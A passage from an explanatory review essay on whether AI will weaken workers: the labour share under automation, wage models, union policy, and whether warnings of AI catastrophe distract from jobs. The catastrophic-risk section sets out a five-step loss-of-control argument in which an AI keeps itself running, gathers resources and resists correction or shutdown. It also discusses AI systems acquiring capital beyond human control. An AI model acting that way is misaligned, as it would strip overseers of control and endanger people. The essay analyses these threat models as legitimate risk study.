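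Poor countries would not necessarily become poorer in absolute terms. Trammell told Patel that high returns could turn modest savings into a lot of consumption, and he advised these countries to invest in AI's supply chain soon. The economist Alex Imas, who took part in the same interview, said the outcome depends on whether AI resembles electricity, whose users gained more than its suppliers, or social media, where the platforms kept the profits.

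### Must the labour share fall to zero?

Trammell points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model in which automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything people can and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than workers, just as everyone outside Italy together earns more than the Italians.

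*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches the same result for an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace a person, much as the $28 machine capped pay in the earlier example. Wages stop rising with the size of the economy, though they need not fall to zero, so labour's share of income shrinks toward zero as computing power expands.

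Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share, but he thinks Trammell and Patel are too quick to conclude that a falling labour share will reach zero. For that to happen while people can still earn something, capital has to keep growing forever. Owners will keep adding capital only while the return covers depreciation plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. If the return falls below that level, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 60 or 80 percent.

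With an elasticity of 2, the formula gives a return on capital that starts at 40 percent and falls towards 16 percent as capital accumulates, but never below it. If machines lose 10 percent of their value each year and savers want another 3 percent, the required return is 13 percent. The actual return always exceeds this, so capital grows without limit. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware could lose 30 percent a year, mostly because better models make it obsolete. The required return would then be 33 percent, so capital would stop growing once it had doubled, and the owners' share would settle at about 48 percent.

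Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than this calculation suggests. Old machines lose value because new ones are better or cheaper, so each dollar invested also buys more. If the price of capital falls by 25 percent a year, a unit that used to cost 1 costs only 0.42 after three years. Even if it earns just 0.16 a year, the return is 38 percent, which is above the required return. A lasting shortage of land or energy, which Albrecht also mentions, would be a more serious barrier. But income would then go to whoever owned the land or energy, which would not help workers who owned neither.

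Workers as a group might still earn a good deal as the economy neared full automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as a bundle of essential tasks and assume that it needs a person until machines can do all of them. If every job had ten such tasks and tasks were automated at random, 65 percent of jobs would still need a person when machines could do 90 percent of tasks, and about 10 percent would when machines could do 99 percent. Average pay in the remaining jobs could hold steady or rise if AI made the remaining human work productive enough.

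Edhan and Hellman also find that automation need not run out of funding as workers lose the income they save from, because owners' savings can grow large enough to pay for further automation alone. This can happen even if the next step of automation lowers total output, provided it moves enough income to owners.

### Would people still pay for people?

Ben Thompson doubts that this would be a problem. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he argues that if robots can do every job, everyone can have every good and service they want, whether or not they own a robot. That doesn't follow, because even if robots could feed everyone, a person with no wages and no capital couldn't buy food unless somebody gave her money.

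Thompson's better argument is that people will keep paying for art, entertainment and company because a human provides them. In 1810, 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture, compared with about 1 percent two centuries later, and most of the work that replaced farming was unimaginable beforehand. He also notes that Trammell and Patel worry about inequality partly because people compare themselves with others. If envy survives abundance, he argues, the desire for human company should too.

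The work he has in mind belongs to what Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls the "relational sector". Imas described an experiment to Patel in which people offered much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, offers for the human-made print fell sharply, while offers for the AI print did not change. Imas thinks this is because buyers value a connection with the artist. If so, human-made work does earn a premium, but that premium is hard to earn on a large scale.

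Whether such work could support the labour share depends on how people spend as they get richer. If 5 percent of spending went on human work and the rest on things machines made, workers would receive about 5 percent of income. They could still be well paid, because in an economy 24 times as large as today's, 5 percent of income would be worth twice as much as 60 percent is now. For the labour share to stay near 60 percent, people would have to lose interest in machine-made goods about as fast as machines could supply them.

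Trammell doubts that they would. He imagines a Mongolian in the distant past who expects automation to provide all the yurts, yogurt and horses that anyone could want, and concludes that people will spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, machines made new things to buy, and the share spent on singers remained negligible. Trammell still considers this the likelier outcome, but he told Patel that it "could go either way". This is a significant concession, because the essay had said that the share paid to robot owners would rise to 1.

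The outcome could depend on the preferences of the richest people. An owner who would rather build more robots than watch a ballet saves more and eventually controls more of the economy's spending. Imas replies that rich people have usually accumulated money for status and then spent it, but he concedes that a few exceptions might be enough if wealth became very concentrated.

### Would the owners keep control?

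Thompson also finds it odd to imagine that AI this capable would still be under human control and obey the property laws of 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this objection much further in *Dos Capital*. He accepts that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but thinks they have left the most doubtful premises unstated. In his view, the argument requires humans to survive, own most of the capital and make sensible decisions about it even though AI can outthink them. It also requires everyone to respect private property on any scale, including the ownership of whole galaxies.

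Trammell and Patel's own reasoning about saving makes the second of these assumptions, that humans keep most of the capital, hard to defend. They expect wealth to flow to the most patient investors with the best returns. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems could own property, they would be those investors and would end up with the capital. If the law prevented AI systems from owning anything, they would find it difficult to trade and run businesses. Growiec and colleagues note that humans lose income that goes to autonomous AI, just as a country's population loses income that goes abroad.

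A legal title would also give little protection against AI that ignored the law. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on one to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. But property rights could weaken in a way that helped workers. Mowshowitz expects voters who still controlled the government to redistribute a great deal of wealth, and Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should be feasible while democracy lasts.

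Doubts about whether people would keep control of AI therefore weaken only part of the case. Workers would lose nearly all of their share of income if machines could replace them in almost everything, capital kept growing much faster than the workforce, and people did not spend enough on human work to make up for it. That would be true even if the owners were not human. The prediction that a few families would own almost everything also requires large and lasting differences in saving or returns, property rights that survive for generations, little redistribution, and AI that stays under human control. Without that control, even the richest families could lose all their capital.

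## The case that AI need not weaken workers

Machines have been taking over tasks for more than two centuries, and wages are far higher than when this began. Some economists conclude that automation usually raises pay and that AI probably will too. The Economic Policy Institute, a pro-labour research group in Washington, accepts that American workers have lost power but blames government policy. Both positions imply that AI need not weaken workers.

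### How automation can raise pay

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe production as a set of tasks that firms give to people or machines. Making a shirt involves designing it, spinning yarn, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. When a machine takes over weaving, demand for weavers falls. But shirts also become cheaper to make, so the industry can sell more of them and may need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.

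The net effect on workers' total pay depends on how much output automation adds. Suppose an industry produces $100 million of output and pays its workers $60 million, and automation then lowers their share from 60 to 54 percent. If output rises by 5 percent, total pay falls to $56.7 million. If output rises by 20 percent, total pay grows to $64.8 million. Workers as a group break even when output rises by about 11 percent.

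The machines that hurt workers most are those that barely outperform them, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies". If a call-centre worker costs $20 an hour and a machine does her job for $19, she loses $20 an hour in pay and the company saves only $1. If the machine costs $2, the company saves $18, and whoever gets that money can spend it on things other people make. Acemoglu and Restrepo's own example is automated customer service, which has replaced people but probably added little to output because its quality is poor.

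New tasks also raise demand for labour. When American farms mechanised between 1850 and 1870, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent. Total demand for labour still grew as industry expanded and created new kinds of factory and clerical work. The labour share in industry rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate how these forces have affected total American pay per person since the Second World War. Each figure is a yearly rate, and the table omits some smaller effects.

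| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of higher productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Effect of automation replacing workers | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Effect of new tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth in total pay per head | 2.5% | 1.33% |

New tasks almost exactly made up for the work that machines took over in the first period, but for only half of it in the second. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these effects from the labour share in each industry. If the share fell by more than changes in wages and equipment costs could explain, they attribute the rest to automation. They acknowledge that a change in employers' power over pay could also lower the labour share and so distort the result.

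*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) identifies new work more directly, from additions to the list of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's work. The Bureau added "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. The paper estimates that most American workers are now in specialities that did not exist in 1940.

They also compared the text of patents with descriptions of jobs. A patent for strengthening fingernails improves what nail technicians sell, while one for sorting mail automatically does what mail handlers do. New job titles appeared where inventions improved what workers produced, but automation did not generate them. The historical record therefore supports optimism about AI only if enough of it helps people offer something new. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but since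 then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

### Can wages rise because the labour share falls?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, make the bolder claim that a falling labour share has itself helped to raise American wages. The average hourly wage is w = λy, where λ is the labour share and y is output per hour. Moving tasks to machines lowers λ but can raise y. If the labour share starts high enough, the gain in output outweighs the smaller share, and the wage rises.

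Their theorem identifies the labour share at which the wage is highest. It assumes a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both labour and capital doubles output. Output per hour then depends only on λ and on k, the amount of capital per hour of work. The wage peaks where a small cut in λ costs workers exactly as much as the extra output gives them:

1/λ = −∂ln y/∂λ

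The labour share that maximises wages therefore depends only on k. Under a further condition on how output responds to λ, exactly one share maximises wages, and it lies between 0 and 100 percent.

Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above this level in all twelve rich countries they studied. For the United States, they calculate that cutting the share by 1 percent of its value, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent, would raise the average wage by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

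The theorem is sound, but the estimates are much less convincing, because they depend on the unit used to measure capital. They rely on a version of the formula from the discussion of full automation. When the elasticity of substitution is 1, close to the 0.92 that Autor and Kausik estimate for the United States, this formula becomes y = Ak^(1−λ), where A is general productivity, k is capital per hour of work and λ is the labour share. With $200 of capital per hour, k is 200, and cutting the labour share from 60 to 55 percent raises output by 30 percent and the wage by about 20 percent. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars makes k 0.2, and the same cut then lowers output by 8 percent and the wage by 15 percent.

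A change of units should not turn a pay rise into a pay cut, but it does here because the formula holds A fixed while λ changes, which implies a different gain in output for each choice of units. Anyone who uses the formula has therefore largely assumed how much output automation adds, which is the main point in dispute. Autor and Kausik use historical data to estimate a correction to the formula, but they take its main term as given.

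They also concede that inequality could grow even if average wages rose. Pay could fall in some sectors, and a smaller labour share would send more income to the relatively few people who own most capital. They warn that this could endanger democratic government, as it has in some mineral-rich countries.

### The argument that policy weakened workers

Bivens and Zipperer (2024) make the Economic Policy Institute's case in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*. They blame slow wage growth on the decline of unions, the erosion of the federal minimum wage and governments' tolerance of high unemployment. All three weaken workers' bargaining power, because a union lets workers threaten to stop work together, a higher minimum wage improves the worst job a person might have to take, and low unemployment shortens the search for another job.

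Their best historical example is the late 1990s, when wages grew well because unemployment was low, even as the internet spread through the economy and productivity growth sped up. The Economic Policy Institute also compares countries that had access to similar technology. Among Americans aged 25 to 64 who finished high school but have no degree, the share with jobs fell from 77 percent in 2000 to 71 percent in 2022, while in Germany it rose from 70 to 83 percent.

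Bivens and Zipperer, writing from the left, challenge the owner-class critique. They agree that income has moved from typical workers to corporate profits and top executives, but they think blaming technology excuses the people who supported the policies that caused this shift. They argue that even a complete ban on AI progress would do nothing for workers.

They give the example of hiring software that automatically rejected people who had been out of work for more than six months. In the mid-2010s some reformers wanted to ban it. A ban might have helped one unemployed person get a job, but only in place of another, because there were too few jobs. More government spending or lower interest rates could have created more jobs.

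Bivens and Zipperer accept that employers can use technology against workers. Trucking companies use electronic monitors to avoid paying drivers for time when their cargo isn't moving. But the same monitors could also prove that a driver had waited for hours at a port and deserved to be paid for it. Bivens and Zipperer think that in the 1950s the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, would have been strong enough to reject the monitors.

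They would therefore make it easier to form unions, keep unemployment low and strengthen benefits such as unemployment insurance. They see little use for labour-market rules aimed specifically at AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* also calls for banning the most egregious uses of AI, but its first priority is collective bargaining.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They argue that technology cannot be the main problem because productivity has grown slowly in recent decades. But so-so automation replaces workers without adding much to productivity, so we would expect slow growth if it were widespread. The comparison with Germany also has another possible explanation. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that robots have done less harm in countries with ageing workforces, such as Germany, because automation saves more money where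 workers are scarce and expensive.

### What if markets are not competitive?

Autor and Kausik say their conclusion fails if the labour share is falling because companies have gained market power. Workers would then get a smaller share without the extra output that is supposed to compensate them. Bivens and Zipperer think employers have considerable market power, because changing jobs can mean a new commute, new childcare and a different health insurer. They point out that large increases in the minimum wage often have no significant effect on employment, which is hard to explain if employers were already paying workers the full value of their work.

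Even a competitive market would not protect every worker. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a competitive economy in which AI can replace some workers but not others. As AI improves, it gets cheaper, and the pay of the workers it can replace falls with its price. Workers it cannot replace, such as nurses and managers, see their pay rise in line with the economy, and the engineers who build AI gain even more. Total output grows, so the winners could compensate the losers, but the market does not make them do so.

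In the same model, a company with a monopoly on AI charges more for it than competing suppliers would. The higher price slows the replacement of workers and reduces their losses, but it also leaves less extra income to share. Competition would therefore be good for most people but, before any compensation, worse than a monopoly for the workers AI can replace.

### Technology and policy are hard to separate

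Bivens and Zipperer treat bargaining power as set by policy, with technology merely reflecting it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, find that bargaining power and technology affect each other. Union contracts, licensing rules or bargaining raise pay in some jobs above what the workers could get elsewhere, and employers have the most to gain from automating these jobs.

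Suppose a union job pays $30 an hour, the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do her work for $25. The employer buys the machine and saves $5 an hour. The worker moves to the $20 job and loses $10 an hour. The economy is also worse off, because it spends $25 on a machine to free a person who adds only $20 in her new job.

Her loss cannot be divided into a share due to technology and a share due to policy. Without the machine she would still earn $30, but the employer would not have bought the machine if the union had never raised the wage above $20. Government policy also affects which machines are worth buying. The American tax system subsidises equipment and taxes employment, which encourages companies to automate work that people could do almost as cheaply.

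Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation pushed Americans out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than those workers could earn elsewhere. They attribute 52 percent of the rise in pay inequality between demographic groups to automation, and about a fifth of that to the loss of these better-paid jobs. They also estimate that cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent, but 60 to 90 percent of this gain was lost because employers automated the wrong jobs. These figures depend on their model, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that technology has had little to do with workers' losses.

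They also complicate the institute's advice. A union that raises pay but has no say over automation gives the employer a stronger reason to buy machines. Contracts that cover the technology can reduce this problem. The Writers Guild of America, for example, won an agreement that lets screenwriters use AI but stops studios from using it to deny them credit for their work. Low unemployment has an advantage because it raises what workers could earn elsewhere as well as their current pay. If the worker in the example could earn $28 elsewhere, replacing her with a $25 machine would cost her only $2 an hour and leave the economy better off.

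### New jobs that AI could also do

A new task helps workers only if people can do it better or more cheaply than machines. New tasks usually met this condition in the past because machines were specialised. A machine that sorted mail could not also learn to paint nails or install solar panels. If AI could learn new work as quickly as people, it could take over many new jobs as soon as they appeared, and the fact that most of today's jobs are new since 1940 would be weak evidence about the future.

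New tasks can greatly raise the share of income that goes to workers. In Wossnig's simulation of an automated economy, that share settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear and about 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation. But the simulation assumes that people do the new tasks, so it cannot show whether they would.

In Restrepo's model, AI can do all valuable work, so new tasks would not preserve labour's share of income. People might keep some jobs, perhaps in hospitality or crafts, but only by working for less than the AI would cost. Average wages would still be higher than before such AI existed, even if workers could no longer claim a steady share of growth.

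The institute's remedies would be much less effective in such an economy. Government spending can keep unemployment low only if companies respond by hiring people, and they would have little reason to if AI could do the extra work more cheaply. A strike would also be a weaker threat. The Roosevelt Institute, which also favours stronger worker organisation, acknowledges that organising might reduce the harm to workers where a technology eliminates many jobs but could not prevent it entirely.

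Bivens and Zipperer said in 2024 that they might be wrong about AI, though they had not yet seen evidence that they were. In a webinar with both of them, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) still put its alarm level at "pretty low". But it said that if AI does cause unprecedented job losses and devalue labour, "Ownership has to be redistributed". In that case the institute would largely agree with the owner-class critique.

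## The catastrophic-risk view and the charge that it distracts from workers

The Economic Policy Institute would support redistributing ownership if AI devalued labour, but this would help workers only if owners could control what they owned. People who put catastrophic risk first doubt that anyone could control AI systems far more capable than humans. They also worry that people will use AI to kill on a huge scale, and stress that nobody could undo the worst of these harms. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

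Many critics think warnings of catastrophic risk from AI help AI companies and draw attention away from workers. They could be right even if the danger is real.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two main ways AI could lead to extinction, one of which is misuse or accident. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. A language model that explained how to make a pathogen could enable small groups to make biological weapons, especially as synthetic genes get cheaper.

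The other is loss of control. The argument has five steps:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then his food did.
2. Almost any aim gives an AI system reason to keep running, gather resources and keep its aim unchanged, because it can't achieve anything once someone has switched it off.
3. AI that can improve itself may do so again and again, and soon far exceed human abilities.
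4. When people notice that the system is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it therefore has reason to resist.
5. A system much better than people at planning and persuasion would probably succeed in resisting.

None of this requires the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. The third step is a forecast, and much depends on it, because if AI improved slowly, people could find and correct mistakes in weaker systems before building stronger ones.

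The psychologist Steven Pinker responds to the whole argument by saying that people should simply not build such a machine. Blake Richards and his co-authors add that an AI system would need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would have reason to preserve humanity until machines could run the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a system with superhuman powers of persuasion could probably get resources without willing human help.

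Richards's objection connects the catastrophic risk to the economic one. If AI's dependence on human workers protects humanity, full automation would remove that protection along with most of workers' bargaining power.

### Why ownership might settle little

Suppose a country gave every citizen an equal share in its AI companies. The dividends would solve much of the income problem under full automation. But if the AI pursued aims that nobody could correct, citizens could lose their dividends and perhaps their lives, just as a few billionaires could if they owned the companies instead.

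The economist Growiec, who calls himself a "doomer", says his colleagues usually assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool that people control. He would divide production into physical work and information processing instead of capital and labour. This puts human minds and AI in the same category, as competitors, and does not presume that humans are in charge.

This answer to the owner-class critique holds only if people lose control of AI. As long as owners control their AI, it matters a great deal who they are. Owners and workers who face the same catastrophe also have different interests in avoiding it, because an owner profits if a gamble with AI succeeds, while a worker may lose her job even then.

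### Butterick's "Skynet fallacy"

Butterick thinks science fiction has misled people about what to fear from AI. He calls this the Skynet fallacy, after the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. One AI chief executive has warned of AI "going Terminator", and an American congressman summed up the risk as evil robots taking over the world. Films need spectacle, but Butterick expects most of the serious harm to be slow and boring. He compares extinction to a lightning strike and the gradual loss of democracy to cancer.

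He also thinks the gradual harms are easier to study. There are centuries of evidence about existing trends that AI could speed up, such as the concentration of wealth, but little history to learn from if AI does something entirely new, such as making hacking far easier.

This is a fair complaint about how people talk about AI, but the five-step argument doesn't depend on robots or films. Butterick retells two versions of it with some sympathy. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips destroys humanity by using up the Earth's resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humans to gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to humans, who now dominate them. Butterick concludes from this comparison that inventing AI doesn't mean we can predict or control its worst effects. If so, it is hard to see how he can be confident that extinction is as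 unlikely as a lightning strike.

An unlikely harm can also deserve more effort than a likely one if it is much worse and irreversible. Butterick could reply that the political change he fears might be irreversible too. That depends on whether people who lost their economic value would also lose political power.

### Who gains from the warnings

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, attacks motives more directly in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He points out that the people who warn loudest about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, are often the people building it. He thinks their warnings turn questions about displaced workers and corporate accountability into abstract puzzles about machine minds. He also thinks the warnings make the companies look like humanity's guardians, a role that requires a lot of capital, little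 regulation and decisions by a few people.

Meanwhile, he argues, software already directs warehouse workers, and hundreds of thousands of content moderators view violent and abusive material so that AI can learn to filter it. He also notes that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to calculate how to do the most good, have funded a lot of AI safety research, and that the movement encourages its members to take jobs in government and AI companies.

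Even if O'Sullivan is right about motives, the danger could still be real. If executives would warn of extinction whether or not they believed in it, their warnings are not evidence either way. It makes more sense to ignore the executives and examine the argument itself, or to listen to people with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winner who left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

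Self-interest can also lead executives to play down catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta also builds AI, so anyone who discounts AI companies' warnings about extinction because of self-interest should also discount their claims that those warnings distract from current problems.

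Some evidence suggests that experts on the two sides differ mainly about what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. On extinction and on jobs, optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and less about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects each dangerous advance to produce a countermeasure, much as spam led to spam filters. Yampolskiy replies that keeping AI safe forever would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

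The podcast guests disagreed more sharply about extinction than about jobs. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, 82 percent of the pairs on extinction contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent of those on employment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also differ in their values. The guests on one podcast don't represent everyone, and a study of what people say can't rule out hidden motives.

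O'Sullivan's best example may support the people he criticises. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them. Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company was always about profit, not saving humanity. But if he is right and the technology is dangerous, the danger is greater than if the companies meant what they said.

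### Profit as a cause of catastrophe

The journalist Garrison Lovely combines concern about workers with concern about catastrophe in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), arguing that profit and competition make advanced AI so dangerous. He says companies want a worker that needs no wages or breaks and can't join a union. He expects such a worker to be so valuable that switching it off would be harder than closing the New York Stock Exchange. He also writes that some influential people would not regard human extinction as a disaster. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error training that many AI systems use, told him that consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

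Profit could lead a company to take too much risk. Suppose it could earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a system before finishing its safety tests, but the early release carried a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so releasing the system looks profitable. Competition adds to the pressure, because if the company waits, a rival may release a similar system first, earning the $10 billion and exposing the world to the same risk.

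In this example the owners keep the profit and everyone else bears nearly all the risk. That fits the owner-class critique well, so the critique could be right about the companies even if its supporters are wrong to dismiss catastrophe.

Changing who owns AI would not necessarily remove the risk of catastrophe. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it ran a secret biological weapons programme and accidentally released anthrax near Sverdlovsk in 1979. Competition can lead governments to cut corners, just as it can companies.

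Lovely also worries about who would benefit from AI if nothing went wrong. He told the radio programme This Is Hell! that AI able to replace most human labour would leave far fewer jobs but produce much more, so the question would be who gets the surplus. OpenAI had promised to give its nonprofit any returns above 100 times what investors put in, but he saw no mechanism to make it share that money with the world. His later book, *Obsolete*, offers a plan for deciding AI's future democratically.

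Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) recommends keeping the two kinds of problem apart. If AI made a doctor much faster, her managers could give her five times as many patients and dismiss four of her colleagues. Whether they did would depend on market incentives, not on the technology. The distinction is useful here because removing the profit motive might persuade a company to wait until its AI was safe, but would not show anyone how to make it safe.

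*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) proposes widening the field of AI safety to include workers. It warns that regulators may end up serving the industry if companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have too much influence over policy, and it calls for workers to have an equal voice. On this view, a safety policy that the companies write for themselves could both neglect workers and leave dangerous systems unchecked.

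### A warning from inside the industry

Dario Amodei also connects the two concerns, but he runs an AI company, Anthropic. In his 20,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he warns about biological weapons and AI that escapes human control, but also about job losses and concentrated wealth. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if progress continued at the same rate, AI would be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years. He predicted it would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reports that he also fears personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the political influence they would bring.

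Amodei proposes progressive taxes, possibly aimed specifically at AI companies. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's warning to billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". Amodei and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but a critic of concentrated power could object that they would still choose who receives the money.

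He also wants AI companies to encourage customers to do more with the same staff instead of cutting jobs. But he admits that the market will produce both approaches and that any competitive AI company will have to serve some of each. This is a significant concession to the owner-class critique, because even a chief executive who worries about job losses expects to sell tools that cause them.

Kahn calls the essay partly a marketing message, since Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it win business customers, though he does not accuse Amodei of insincerity. He also notes that Amodei's predictions have a mixed record. Early in 2025 Amodei said AI would write up to 90 percent of code within six to nine months. This was largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the figure was 20 to 40 percent.

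Quartz takes Amodei's essay to mean that the rewards of AI are so great that nobody competing to build it can be trusted to slow it down. If that is right, it applies to Anthropic too, and Amodei largely agrees with Lovely about the danger of competition. The essay also fits poorly with the claim that executives talk about extinction to avoid talking about jobs, since Amodei talks about both.

### Do warnings about extinction make people worry less about jobs?

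The simplest version of the distraction charge is that people who hear about extinction care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first was in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

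Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi based the texts on real news stories but had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated statements about AI, including some about the likelihood and seriousness of various harms it might cause.

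The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. A dash means the published article gives no estimate for that experiment.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
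| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11* |

The headlines made people somewhat more concerned about existential harm, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and job losses were among their most pressing worries.

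Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction charge. It just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment's results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

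Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following the news for years. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes put the result more cautiously than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

### What moves people to act

People can worry about something without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

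Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction did worst and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, though they did not test these explanations.

The results are only partly encouraging for the owner-class critique. Messages about inequality also did badly, which suggests that people respond more to the threat to jobs than to the question of who gets the money. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw the risk as political, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The survey forced people to choose between messages, so it shows which were most persuasive but not whether any would lead to action.

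Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations and want stronger rules against catastrophic risk. They hope that concern about jobs and children will create support for safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, and that these measures will also help prevent a catastrophe. Their plan would use workers' worries to win support for rules against catastrophe, whereas the distraction charge is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from those worries. Workers might gain little from the plan, since an AI system could pass every safety test and still replace them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge a different risk, that such a campaign could end in shallow measures such as parental controls for chatbots.

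### Money, lobbying and lawmakers' time

Opinion surveys can't show whether extinction risk has displaced workers from the priorities of governments and funders. A foundation could move its grants from labour research to AI safety without any voter changing her mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same point about the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. It also cites scholars who argue that influential policy agendas make AI's documented harms less visible.

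O'Sullivan offers some evidence for this. Britain created a government taskforce to study extreme risks from AI, and the taskforce later became part of a permanent institute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination, but its strictest requirements applied to the developers of the largest models.

Other evidence counts against the charge of distraction. Swoboda and colleagues note that Biden's order also dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, including its provisions on both catastrophic risk and current harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several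 bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk from the largest models.

Jacobin blames that veto on a pressure campaign by the technology industry. The industry fought hard against a bill based on the risk of extinction, which is some evidence that talk of extinction doesn't protect companies from regulation. But a company could still welcome talk that makes its products sound powerful while opposing the rules.

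Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that warnings about extinction caused the investment boom. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the growth and the warnings. They add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have dominated policy debates, usually by playing down the risks of their products.

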